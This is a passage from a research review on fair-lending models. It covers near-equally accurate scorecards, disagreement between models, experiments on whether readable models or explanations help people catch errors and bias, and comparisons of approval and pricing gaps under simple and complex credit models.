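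Simple model classes are easier to search thoroughly. In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) used a solver that can prove it has found the largest and smallest possible gaps among scorecards of a given accuracy and length. They ran it on five random samples of 500 people, drawn from the records of 29,986 credit card customers in Taiwan. The table gives the range of gaps between women and men in predicted default rates, in percentage points and averaged over the samples. A positive number means the scorecard predicted default more often for women.

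| Margin | Up to 15 non-zero weights | Up to 9 non-zero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −5.9 to 16.0 | no scorecard accurate enough |
| 5% | −7.7 to 18.5 | 1.7 to 9.8 |
| 10% | −12.0 to 21.5 | 0.9 to 12.4 |
| 20% | −13.7 to 23.6 | −5.3 to 17.6 |

The margin is a percentage of the gap between the best scorecard's error rate and the error rate from predicting the same outcome for everyone. If those rates were 15 and 22 percent, a 1 percent margin would be 0.07 percentage points, or less than one extra mistake per 500 people. Within that 1 percent margin, a developer could choose a scorecard that predicted default 16 percentage points more often for women or one that predicted it 6 percentage points more often for men.

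These ranges probably overstate what a lender could achieve. The solver measured the gaps on the same 500 people it used to fit the scorecards, so the gaps may partly reflect chance patterns in that sample, and the results varied considerably between samples. The scorecards could also use sex as an input, which US lenders are not allowed to do. One scorecard that Langlade and colleagues print adds two points towards predicted default if the person is female.

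The right-hand column shows a disadvantage of very short scorecards. With at most nine weights and a margin of 10 percent, even the scorecard most favourable to women predicted default slightly more often for women than for men, on average. Langlade and colleagues conclude that a lender with these requirements cannot avoid the disparity, and suggest that such findings could serve as legal arguments. But whether the disparity is avoidable depends on the model class the lender chooses. On the same samples, flowcharts with only four decision points could favour either sex by a large amount. If a regulator imposed lighter duties on lenders that use short scorecards, it could encourage lenders to choose models with fewer fair alternatives and then cite the lack of alternatives in their defence.

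Dai and colleagues found larger gains by searching over decisions instead of formulas. Suppose a lender refuses a woman because its model estimates a 45 percent chance that she will repay. Refusing her has a 55 percent chance of being correct, so approving her instead lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 0.1. If the lender accepts a drop in accuracy of half a percentage point, it can give up five correct predictions per 1,000 applicants, enough for 50 such approvals. If 300 of those applicants are women, their approval rate rises by 17 percentage points. In the German Credit data, changes of this kind removed the whole gap between men and women while lowering accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

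A lender couldn't copy this method as it is, because the method partly uses applicants' sex to choose whose decisions to change. It also gives equal weight to rejecting someone who would repay and approving someone who would default, while a lender usually loses much more on a default than it earns on a good loan. Dai and colleagues also tried drawing models of nearly equal accuracy at random and checking the gap afterwards. With an accuracy margin of two points, the fairest of 40 such models would typically cut the gap in German Credit by 46 percent, but results on their other datasets were mixed.

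Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) handle the lender's costs more realistically in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. Their method looks for a model with a smaller disparity while limiting each kind of error separately, so an alternative can't qualify by accepting many more defaulters in exchange for fewer wrongful refusals. They applied it to consumer-finance datasets and found that models can discriminate unnecessarily without the developer intending it. They designed the method for plaintiffs and regulators as well as lenders.

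### Where the search disappoints

A model that narrows the gap among past applicants may not do so among new ones. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) finds that a less discriminatory model can almost always be identified in hindsight for a fixed group of people, but that predicting how the model will perform on others is harder. A lender therefore has to test its chosen alternative on applicants whose records it did not use in the search.

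Near-equal models sometimes share the same fault. Jain and colleagues simulated a hospital choosing patients for a care programme with limited places, where patients with enough chronic illnesses qualified. They generated near-equal models using four methods, including scorecards and neural networks. Even in the fairest selection that any method produced, the Black patients chosen had about 1.2 times as many chronic illnesses as the white patients chosen, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get in. A selection with the same share of qualified patients could have lowered this ratio to about 0.9. Depending on the method, 10 to 30 percent of qualified patients were not chosen by any model.

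The comparison is harsh because the ideal selection relied on knowing which patients would turn out to qualify, which no hospital knows in advance, just as no lender knows who will repay. But the result shows the limits of switching models. If reliable borrowers with little credit history look risky in the lender's data, every accurate model fitted to those data may refuse them, and the lender would need different data to recognise them.

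### Evidence that disagreement can be mild

In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) found much less disagreement between models than the worst case allows. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending. They used data on about 17,500 releases to build new scorecards with whole-number weights, and searched for ones with small differences in error rates between groups. They found 78 scorecards within a one-point margin and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019.

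Two scorecards drawn at random agreed about a person 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent of people. Singh and Castillo also proved a minimum for average agreement, given the number of models and their average error rate. If 78 models each misclassified 30 percent of people, for example, the minimum would be about 57 percent. The scorecards' agreement was far above the minimum because their errors overlapped, even though their weights differed considerably. Most disagreements concerned people close to the cutoff.

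Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements may have reduced conflicts between predictions. Every scorecard had to have small gaps in error rates and satisfy monotonicity constraints, whereas Marx and colleagues required only accuracy. A lender that imposes sensible constraints before comparing models may therefore have fewer conflicting predictions to resolve.

The two studies' results are broadly consistent. If 70 percent of people got the same prediction from all 78 scorecards, the other 30 percent got conflicting predictions, which is well within the range of 4 to 53 percent that Marx and colleagues found. The 30 percent is also a minimum, because Singh and Castillo didn't search for equally accurate models that would change a particular person's prediction. When Marx and colleagues simply fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to the COMPAS data with varying settings, they found an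 ambiguity of only 10 percent, compared with 44 percent when they deliberately searched for models that would change people's predictions.

### Averaging, abstaining, randomising and reporting

The obvious remedy is to average the models. Singh and Castillo object that this makes the result harder to interpret. That is true if the lender combines the models' decisions by vote, but averaging the points on several scorecards produces another scorecard, perhaps with more bands, that a clerk can still add up. Averaging reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but the lender still has to choose which models to include, and averaging can't help people whom all of them misjudge.

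*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that uses disagreements between models to find errors. Suppose one model predicts an average default rate of 30 percent for a group of 200 borrowers and another predicts 15 percent. If 17 percent of them defaulted, the first model is clearly wrong about the group, and the method lowers its predictions there. The method repeats this until the two models disagree substantially about only a small share of people. On five datasets, including German Credit, the models in each pair quickly became almost identical. Each correction also improves accuracy on the data used.

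Lenders using this method couldn't check disagreements about refused applicants, because those applicants have no repayment records. A scorecard with dozens of corrections for particular groups would also no longer be simple to read.

When models disagree, a lender could instead abstain from an automated decision and pass the application to a loan officer. Lockfisch and colleagues found that abstaining made diagnoses more accurate and consistent. The cost depends on how many applications need review. If a lender's models disagreed as often as Singh and Castillo's, and the lender required all of them to agree, it would have to review about 30 percent of applications by hand. Some groups could face more delays than others. In Watson-Daniels and colleagues' rearrest data, 98 percent of Hispanic people had ambiguous estimates, compared with 49 percent of white people and 39 percent of African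 Americans. The loan officer may also have no information beyond what the models had.

Randomising is the most direct way to avoid refusing the same people every time. Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery in which the top-ranked people got three quarters of the places and the next group entered a weighted draw for the rest. If a lender had 400 loans to give, the 300 strongest applicants would each get one, and the next 200 would compete for the remaining 100. The lottery reduced the share of selected patients who qualified by less than one percentage point in one setting and by about two in another. Lotteries suit programmes with a fixed number of places better than lending, where a lender can usually fund everyone above its cutoff. A US lender would also have trouble writing an adverse action notice for someone who lost a draw.

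Singh and Castillo prefer to give each person the most favourable prediction that any of the models makes. In their test, this raised accuracy from about 65 percent for the ordinary scorecards to 71 percent, but it also raised the share of reoffenders the tool missed from 17 to 31 percent. They defend this approach by analogy with the rule that doubt should favour the defendant. The analogy is weaker in lending, because a bad loan harms the borrower as well as the lender. But a lender could apply the idea in a limited way, for example by offering a smaller loan when its models disagree.

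Marx and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting ambiguity and discrepancy in the same way as error rates. An examiner could then see how many decisions depended on the choice of model, and a lender could flag the affected refusals for anyone reviewing a complaint, though this wouldn't settle any individual case. The lender would also have to report how it searched for rival models. If it only refitted its regression with different settings, it could report an ambiguity of 10 percent when a full search would find 44 percent.

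## Experiments with people: whether simple models help overseers find errors

Rudin claims that people detect bias more easily in a readable model. Researchers can test this on people by showing one group a model's formula, hiding it from another, and comparing how many faults each group catches.

A loan officer who reviews applications needs to notice when the scorecard has misjudged a particular person. A validator (a specialist who checks a bank's models) or an outside examiner also needs to notice patterns, such as a model refusing reliable borrowers from one group more often than those from another, because a single refusal rarely reveals discrimination. Being able to predict what the model will do helps with both jobs, but a person can predict a score of 569 exactly without knowing whether it is sensible for that applicant.

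### Guessing apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and nearly always the same prediction. The model used two of these facts for some participants and all eight for others. Within each group, some saw the model's weights as well as the prediction (a clear model), and others saw only the prediction (an opaque one). The clear two-input model added $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom.

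In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each. For each of twelve more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model. The researchers measured how well people could simulate the model by the distance between their guess and its prediction, and how closely they followed it by the distance between their final estimate and its prediction.

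People with the clear two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. The test statistics imply that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than in the other groups with a model, a large effect. But they followed the model no more closely than people with the opaque eight-input version did. The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference between groups. Following the model more closely on ordinary apartments would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were on those apartments.

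The last two apartments were unusual. One, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people with an opaque model did, by about 0.2 standard deviations, even though seeing it might have helped them catch the error. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with any version of the model priced it less accurately than people with no model, and those with a clear version did worse than those with an opaque one.

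A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten to resemble typical US prices, closely replicated these results. The gap on the three-bathroom apartment was about 0.3 standard deviations. This is a modest effect, but it is the opposite of what a regulator would assume in giving readable models lighter duties.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) found a slight difference in the opposite direction in a task about bicycle demand. People who saw a transparent model had an average error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for those who saw an opaque one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment measured overall accuracy, not whether people caught the model's mistakes.

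### Was it information overload?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, in which the numbers describing the model distracted people from the apartment. Their third experiment, with 1,000 people, had given some evidence for this. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model, then saw its predictions and revised their estimates. Someone who first said $1 million, saw a prediction of $1.4 million and settled on $1.2 million had moved halfway towards the prediction. On average, people moved about as far towards the clear two-input model as towards the opaque eight-input one. Calling the opaque model a "human expert" made no significant difference. This time, people with clear models corrected the predictions for unusual apartments as well as anyone else, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment by itself.

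The fourth experiment tested the explanation on 800 people, using only the two-input model. For the unusual apartments, about half saw a red message warning of an odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the inflated predictions than people with the opaque model, by about 0.4 standard deviations. With the message, people departed further from the model's predictions, and the difference between the two groups disappeared for one apartment and was no longer significant for the other.

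Overload could explain these results, but a visible calculation may also make a price look justified, and the warning may have given people a reason to doubt it. If the quantity of numbers were the problem, eight visible weights should have made the mismatch harder to notice than two did, and the researchers saw no strong sign of this. The eight weights did seem to cause trouble on ordinary apartments, where people who saw them were the worst at simulating the model and estimating prices. Under either explanation, the warning depended on somebody knowing in advance which combination the model handled badly.

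Poretschkin's manual scorecard has a combination like this. It can give a borrower more points for a worse record of late payments, and a clerk could add up the points correctly without noticing the problem.

### Seeing the weights of a biased loan model

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the question about lending. The researchers fitted logistic regressions to loans from the website Prosper, after assigning each borrower an invented gender so that women were less likely to repay. One version of the model used gender. Another used the borrower's college instead, which was a proxy for gender because some were women's colleges. The researchers asked 350 lay participants to judge whether ten applicants would repay on time. Everyone saw the model's prediction, and some also saw a chart of how much each characteristic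 had counted for or against the applicant.

The model was a logistic regression, and the chart showed how much each input contributed to its prediction. When the model used gender, people who saw the chart were more likely to recognise that it was unfair. But when it used college, a proxy for gender, the chart made no significant difference to how fair they thought it was. Participants missed the proxy, and some accepted the model's ranking of the colleges. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college".

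Seeing the chart also made people's decisions less equal. With either version of the model, people who saw the chart predicted repayment for fewer women than people who didn't see it, even when those who saw it had noticed the bias. Their accuracy rose, but the researchers had built the gender gap into the repayment data, so agreeing with the bias counted as accurate.

Goyal and colleagues then told everyone that the model favoured men, and told some which colleges were mainly for women. This led people with the college-based model and the chart to make more favourable predictions for women, but their decisions were still not significantly more equal than those of people who had received neither the chart nor the disclosure. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports better results from explaining a model's fairness instead of its formula, in a parole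 task with simulated recommendations.

The participants had little chance of finding the pattern by watching the predictions. The model predicted repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It takes roughly 100 people in each group to tell a 60 percent rate from a 40 percent rate with reasonable confidence. A reviewer who sees applications one at a time would have to keep count of the predictions for men and women, whatever type of model produced the scores.

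### Bankers who knew about the bias

Professionals might do better than laypeople. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and half from human resources (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had played a game in which they received 100 units of money, saw it grow to 300, and chose how much to give back to the lender. Each banker chose between two applicants twelve times, and the researchers paid them according to what one of their chosen applicants gave back. Some bankers decided alone. Others saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, or from a "fair" model that didn't. Both models were random forests, and each recommendation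 came with an explanation that graded every characteristic with pluses and minuses. The human resources staff did the same with a hiring task.

The researchers warned people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, so they were testing whether professionals would correct a known pattern, which should be easier than discovering one. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women, and the fair model removed this preference. The generic model, which strongly favoured men, led people to discriminate against women instead, and also against Italians.

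Even when a model clearly recommended one applicant, people chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. German and Italian participants also tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. In interviews, participants said they lacked guidance on when to override a recommendation and rarely learned how their decisions had turned out. They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

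Every model in this study came with explanations, so the study can't show whether explanations helped or hurt. However, a visible minus sign next to "female", together with an explicit warning, was not enough to make experienced staff remove the bias.

### Loan officers who caught mistakes

Field experiments with loan evaluators are more encouraging. In *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants, and only some saw the algorithm's rationale. Joint decisions were better than those made by either the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

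Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that seeing the algorithm's rationale didn't make evaluators disagree with it much more often, but helped them choose when to disagree. They did best when the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed inconsistent with one another, and disagreeing too often made decisions worse. Collaboration reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted.

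*1 + 1 > 2?* (2025) describes a similar experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators who had only extra information, or only explanations of the machine's decisions, did not improve on the machine's performance. Evaluators who had both had a lower default rate than the machine alone and narrowed the gender gap. More information therefore helped these professionals, contrary to what a simple overload theory would predict. The two papers share authors and have similar designs, so they may not be independent evidence.

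Both experiments tested whether people could spot the machine's errors, and in both the evaluators had facts to compare with the machine's reasons. The evaluators worked with machine-learning algorithms that came with explanations, not with simple formulas. If explanations of a complex model's output can make overrides more accurate, this benefit of transparency doesn't require a simple model.

Other lending studies suggest that human review is most useful when reviewers know something the model doesn't. Costello, Down and Mehta found in a randomised experiment that professional lenders made better decisions when they could adjust a machine's credit score. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, used records from a small-business lender and found that loan officers added more to profits when they gathered "soft" information, which doesn't appear in the standard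 data. People can do considerably worse without a model's help. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found in a randomised comparison in car lending that algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2 percent more profit than human underwriting and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

Over-reliance means following a model's advice more than its accuracy justifies. *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, measured how explanations affect it. The study gave 257 medical students 15 diagnostic cases each, with advice from the language model GPT-4 that was right 73.4 percent of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. The explanations made students trust all the advice more but did not help them tell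 good advice from bad.

On these figures, explanations still help on balance, with a net gain of about 1.9 points when the two effects are weighted by how often the advice was right. (Khanna and colleagues report 3.2, which appears to leave out the losses.) The gain would disappear if the advice were right only about 52 percent of the time. But an overseer's job is to catch the model's errors, and explanations did harm when the model was wrong.

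Experience may not prevent this. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a study in which researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington gave recommendations to 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals. Those who also received explanations made worse decisions than those who received only recommendations. The explanations in both studies were written arguments, which may persuade people more than a table of points does.

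### People who would rather not know

A formula also can't help an overseer who doesn't look at it. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers and decide who should receive real loans of $10,000. Participants were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that it penalised non-white or female borrowers. But *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that only about 45 percent chose to see the explanation, while about 80 percent looked at the AI's risk prediction.

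Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than others to avoid explanations, by about 10 percentage points in one version of the experiment. The difference almost vanished when the explanations contained no demographic information, which suggests that these participants were avoiding evidence of discrimination. A bank's staff may have a similar incentive, since the bank profits when loans are repaid. Outside examiners don't have that incentive, which is a reason to give them access to models even if the bank has its own reviewers.

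Participants in a second experiment made a plainer error. They considered a borrower whom the AI rated as high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and said what they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time. This made the explanation more useful, because they would know to distrust the rating if the gap had caused it, but the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6 percent.

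### Would trained validators do better?

The apartment experiments are weak evidence about bank supervision. The participants were laypeople who earned a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, regardless of accuracy. They had at most ten practice apartments and saw one model in one field. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that data scientists or specialists might behave differently. Goyal and colleagues' participants were also laypeople, and each judged only 20 applicants.

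The objection about expertise is weaker for loan officers than for validators. The Joint Research Centre's participants worked in the relevant professions, and the researchers paid them by results. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* finds that loan officers, whose attention is also limited, can use only a few of the informative figures in a file and concentrate on striking ones, such as large jumps in cash flow. They use these to decide where to ask further questions, much as the red message directed people to the odd apartments. *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) finds that, at a major Chinese bank, officers short of attention more often rejected applicants of low social and economic status without careful review.

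A validator may have weeks, thousands of past applications, and software that changes one input at a time and records how the score changes. She can count refusals by group instead of trying to notice a pattern from memory. None of these experiments gave participants such tools, so their failure to spot a proxy by eye is weak evidence that a validator would miss it.

There is some evidence that a readable formula helps overseers find errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their trick apartments by reading their own model, which made it easy to see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They write that the same analysis would have been harder with an opaque model. The researchers found this flaw using the same weight that failed to alert the participants. However, they were looking for a weakness, understood regression and had built the model themselves.

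*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) reports a small experiment on repair. Its 42 participants received information about how a deliberately weakened model worked, then adjusted its predictions. Their average error was 99.31, 18 percent lower than the model's 120.56. Every participant received the information, either through a chatbot or as fixed questions and answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without it. They also corrected only individual predictions and did not rebuild the model.

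A more direct test would be to plant the same faults in a scorecard and a set of boosted trees, then give validators equal time, records and software to find and fix them. If the validators working on the scorecard fixed many more faults, that would be much stronger evidence for lightening the duties on simple models than the apartment experiments are against it.

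## Loan records: group disparities under simple and complex models

Loan records can show what happens to applicants when a lender replaces a simple model with a complex one, while experiments with people test how well someone can oversee a model. In US credit card and mortgage data, complex models narrowed some gaps between racial groups and widened others.

### A regulator who sees only a summary

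Blattner and colleagues used the credit files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012 to test the regulator's choice between simple models and summaries of complex ones. They fitted boosted trees with 518 inputs to 80 percent of the files and tested them on the rest. The trees estimated each person's chance of repaying over the next two years, and a simulated lender approved everyone whose estimated chance was at least 85 percent. None of the models used race as an input.

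The simulated regulator can't understand the trees, so she summarises them with a linear regression of their predictions on five of the inputs. She requires the regression's weights to match ones she has chosen. The lender complies by adding a correction based on those five inputs to each prediction, and keeps the rest of its model. A general-purpose summary uses the inputs that best predict repayment, such as the share of a person's accounts with any late payment. A targeted summary uses those that best predict whether someone belongs to a racial or ethnic minority, such as the average credit card limit.

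| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates | Gap in average scores | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no restriction | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, general-purpose summary | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, targeted summary | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five-input regression, lender sets weights | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Five-input regression, regulator sets weights | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

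The gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means non-minority applicants did better. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

With either summary, the trees had a smaller approval gap than the five-input regressions and predicted more accurately. The ranking changes slightly for average scores, where the regression with the regulator's weights had the smallest gap. A regulator concerned about interest rates, which can depend on the whole score and not just on whether it passes a cutoff, might prefer that regression despite its larger errors.

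Most of the simple model's loss of accuracy came from dropping inputs, not from switching from trees to regression. The lender's five-input regression had an error 0.0169 higher than the unrestricted trees. A linear regression with all 518 inputs had an error of 0.0959, which is 0.0025 higher than the trees, so the 513 missing inputs account for the other 0.0144. The five-input regression was also a weak example of a simple model. An even shorter formula, a logistic regression whose only input was a commercial credit score, had an error of 0.1031, as low as that of the trees with the targeted summary. That score, however, is the output of another company's model.

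The regulator in the simulation is unusually well equipped. She chooses her weights by fitting her own boosted trees to the lender's data, using race labels and a penalty for the gap between groups. An agency that couldn't do this might require the wrong weights.

### When full transparency is better

Blattner and colleagues also prove when a regulator should insist on a simple model. Let f be the score the lender would like to give each applicant, f* the score the regulator would like to give, and x the few inputs she can follow. Allowing a complex model and summarising it is better for her if

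min E[(f − f* − βx)²] < min E[(f* − βx)²]

where E is the average over applicants and each side uses the weights β that make it smallest. The left side is the part of their disagreement that her summary misses. The right side is the part of her own preferred score that a simple model can't reproduce. Full transparency can therefore win when the two disagree widely, or when a simple model loses little accuracy.

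An example in the paper uses invented numbers and assumes that only past default and having a home-equity credit line matter. Half the applicants have defaulted before and half have a credit line, and the two are independent. The lender wants to add 2 points for having a credit line and deduct 2 for not having one. The regulator fears a recession, when such lines may signal trouble, and wants to deduct 1 point for having one and add 1 for not having one. The lender and regulator agree about past default.

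If the regulator's summary covers only past default, the lender's complex model gives every applicant a score 3 points away from the one she wants, a squared error of 9. A simple model that ignores credit lines is off by only 1 point, a squared error of 1, so she should require it. If she instead wanted to adjust scores for credit lines by 1.5 points in the same direction as the lender, the complex model would be off by 0.5 points and the simple one by 1.5, so she should allow the complex model. In both cases, a summary that covers credit lines would give her exactly the scores she wants.

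The result differs if the lender and regulator agree about every applicant's risk but care about different mixes of applicants. An unrestricted model then suits both, because it can match the agreed risk for every applicant. A simple model has to misjudge some applicants, and the lender and regulator would disagree about which errors to accept. The proofs assume that the regulator knows how the inputs and repayment are distributed, and that she and the lender both judge scores by squared error.

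In a second test on the credit card data, the regulator cared only about a recession. Blattner and colleagues assumed that 50,000 refused applicants would all default in a bad economy and all repay in a good one. The trees with a targeted summary had a recession error of 0.156, compared with 0.175 for a simple model with the regulator's weights. The lender in this test gave good times a weight of 80 percent. Its overall error was 0.131 with the summarised trees, 0.142 with the regulator's simple model and 0.123 with a simple model of its own choosing. On these figures, the lender gains from the complex model only if the alternative is the regulator's simple model, although Blattner and colleagues conclude that the lender benefits too.

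### A second comparison on credit card applicants

Blattner and Spiess (2023) found smaller approval gaps under complex models even without any restriction. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, their study for the US research non-profit FinRegLab, used the credit records of more than 600,000 people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. For each model, they set the cutoff so that the predicted default rate among approved applicants was 5 percent.

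| Model | Inputs | AUC | Minority approval rate ÷ majority rate | Gap in average predicted default risk | Same gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 44 | 0.820 | 0.66 | 10 points | 0.57 |
| Small neural network | 44 | 0.802 | 0.68 | 9 points | 0.56 |
| Boosted trees | 652 | 0.871 | 0.73 | 12 points | 0.57 |
| Larger neural network | 652 | 0.860 | 0.81 | 10 points | 0.55 |

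A lender that approved 60 of every 100 majority applicants would approve about 40 of every 100 minority applicants at a ratio of 0.66, and about 49 at a ratio of 0.81. Six other models from technology companies had ratios between 0.68 and 0.73.

The boosted trees had a wider gap between groups in average predicted risk than the logistic regression did, although Blattner and Spiess describe the complex models as having smaller disparities on all their measures. Better predictions are usually more spread out, because the model distinguishes between more people, and this widens the gap between the groups' averages. Relative to the spread of predictions, the gap was the same for both models. An approval ratio depends instead on how many people in each group fall on either side of the cutoff. A lender that switched from the regression to the trees and based interest rates on predicted risk could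 therefore approve a larger share of minority applicants but charge them more on average.

Modeling technique alone seems to matter little here. The logistic regression and the small network used the same 44 inputs and had nearly the same approval ratio. The boosted trees and the larger network shared 652 inputs, yet their ratios were further apart than those of the trees and the logistic regression. A rule that put trees and networks together in a "complex" tier would not account for that difference.

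Part of the larger network's advantage may come from its cutoff, which allowed a predicted default risk of up to 25 percent, compared with 15 percent for the logistic regression. The approval ratio generally rises as lenders relax the cutoff, and a lender that approved everyone would have a ratio of 1 with any model. This makes the results hard to compare with those of Blattner and colleagues, who found a wider approval gap with unrestricted trees than with the simple model. They applied one 85 percent cutoff to every model, used a simple model with only five inputs, and tested only people who had obtained a card.

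The models in the FinRegLab study were also less refined than the ones lenders use. The credit bureau had hidden the names of some inputs, which limited what developers could do by hand, and nobody had made the usual fair-lending revisions. Blattner and Spiess expect the gaps to be smaller at real lenders.

Blattner and Spiess found that simple models held up no better than complex ones, in accuracy or approval ratios, when the applicants changed. They tested both on a second set of applicants, with more people from areas where many Black and Hispanic households live. The result contradicts what some lenders had reported from experience, that simple models cope better with such changes.

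### Explanation tools on simple and complex models

Blattner and Spiess also tested free explanation tools and tools from seven companies on these models. The better tools identified inputs that mattered for refusals and for group gaps in both simple and complex models, while the worst did no better than picking inputs at random. The difference between good and bad tools was larger for complex models, so a lender that uses boosted trees takes a greater risk if it buys the wrong tool.

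In one task, each tool had to propose changes that would get a refused applicant approved. Two tools' proposals for the same person had no input in common in 62 percent of cases for the logistic regression and 88 percent for the boosted trees. The tools agreed more on the simpler model, though some of the difference is expected because overlap is more likely with its 44 inputs than with the boosted trees' 652. The comparison also counted proposals as disagreeing if they changed closely related but different inputs, such as payments 30 and 60 days late. In a separate test of what had caused group gaps, most disagreements among the better tools disappeared once Blattner and Spiess grouped related inputs.

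Lenders that use logistic regression often try to reduce a gap between groups by finding the inputs that contribute most to it, then dropping or changing them. When Blattner and Spiess dropped the inputs that companies had identified as contributing most, the gap barely changed and accuracy fell considerably. Automated methods that searched for models with both high accuracy and small gaps did better. Some of these methods use race labels while fitting the model, and some lenders fear that this would count as unequal treatment, even if the finished model does not use an applicant's race.

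### Mortgage rates and mortgage approvals

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal*, compared logistic regression with machine learning for predicting default on US mortgages. They found that switching to machine learning was less likely to lower the predicted default risk of Black and Hispanic borrowers than that of other borrowers. In a simple model of a competitive mortgage market, the switch also widened differences in interest rates, both between groups and within them.

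A complex model can widen gaps by inferring an applicant's race from other inputs, or by fitting the relationship between inputs and default more closely. Fuster and colleagues attribute the wider differences in rates mainly to the closer fit. Slides about their study illustrate this with a curve and two groups, one more spread out than the other. With invented numbers, suppose true default rates are 4, 5 and 10 percent for people whose debt payments take 20, 30 and 40 percent of their income. Two groups are the same size. Everyone in group A is at 30 percent of income, while half of group B is at 20 percent and half is at 40.

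| | Straight line | True curve |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6% | 5% |
| Group B, low debt | 3% | 4% |
| Group B, high debt | 9% | 10% |
| Group B, average | 6% | 7% |

The best-fitting straight line predicts the same average risk for both groups. A flexible model fits the true curve, which raises the predicted risk for everyone in group B and lowers it for group A, even though the model has learned nothing about group membership. If the curve bent the other way, group B would benefit instead.

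A scorecard can have the same effect. With one band for each of the three debt levels, its points would follow the curve exactly, and the two-point gap would appear in a formula that anyone can read. The effect in this example depends on how closely the model fits the data, which developers can change while still using logistic regression.

In a column for VoxEU, Fuster and colleagues explain that the unequal effects appear in the interest rates offered to people who get a mortgage, while disadvantaged groups benefit in decisions about who gets one. FinRegLab similarly summarizes *Predictably Unequal* as predicting that approvals would rise in every group and average prices would rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Both can happen if better predictions help lenders identify some safe applicants they used to refuse and some existing borrowers who are riskier than they thought. An overseer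 would therefore favor the change if they checked only approval rates but object if they checked only interest rates.

These results point in the same direction as FinRegLab's. Its boosted trees also had a better approval ratio and a wider gap in predicted risk than its logistic regression. But the interest rates and approvals in *Predictably Unequal* come from a simulated market, not from lenders that changed models.

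### Online and face-to-face lenders

Actual interest rates also depend on how lenders set prices. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues found in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (2022) that Latino and Black borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, which cost them more than $450 million a year in total. To separate discrimination from risk, the researchers used the fees that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, charge lenders for taking on the risk of default. A lender that has paid the fee no longer bears that risk, so default risk can't justify charging different rates to two borrowers with the same fee.

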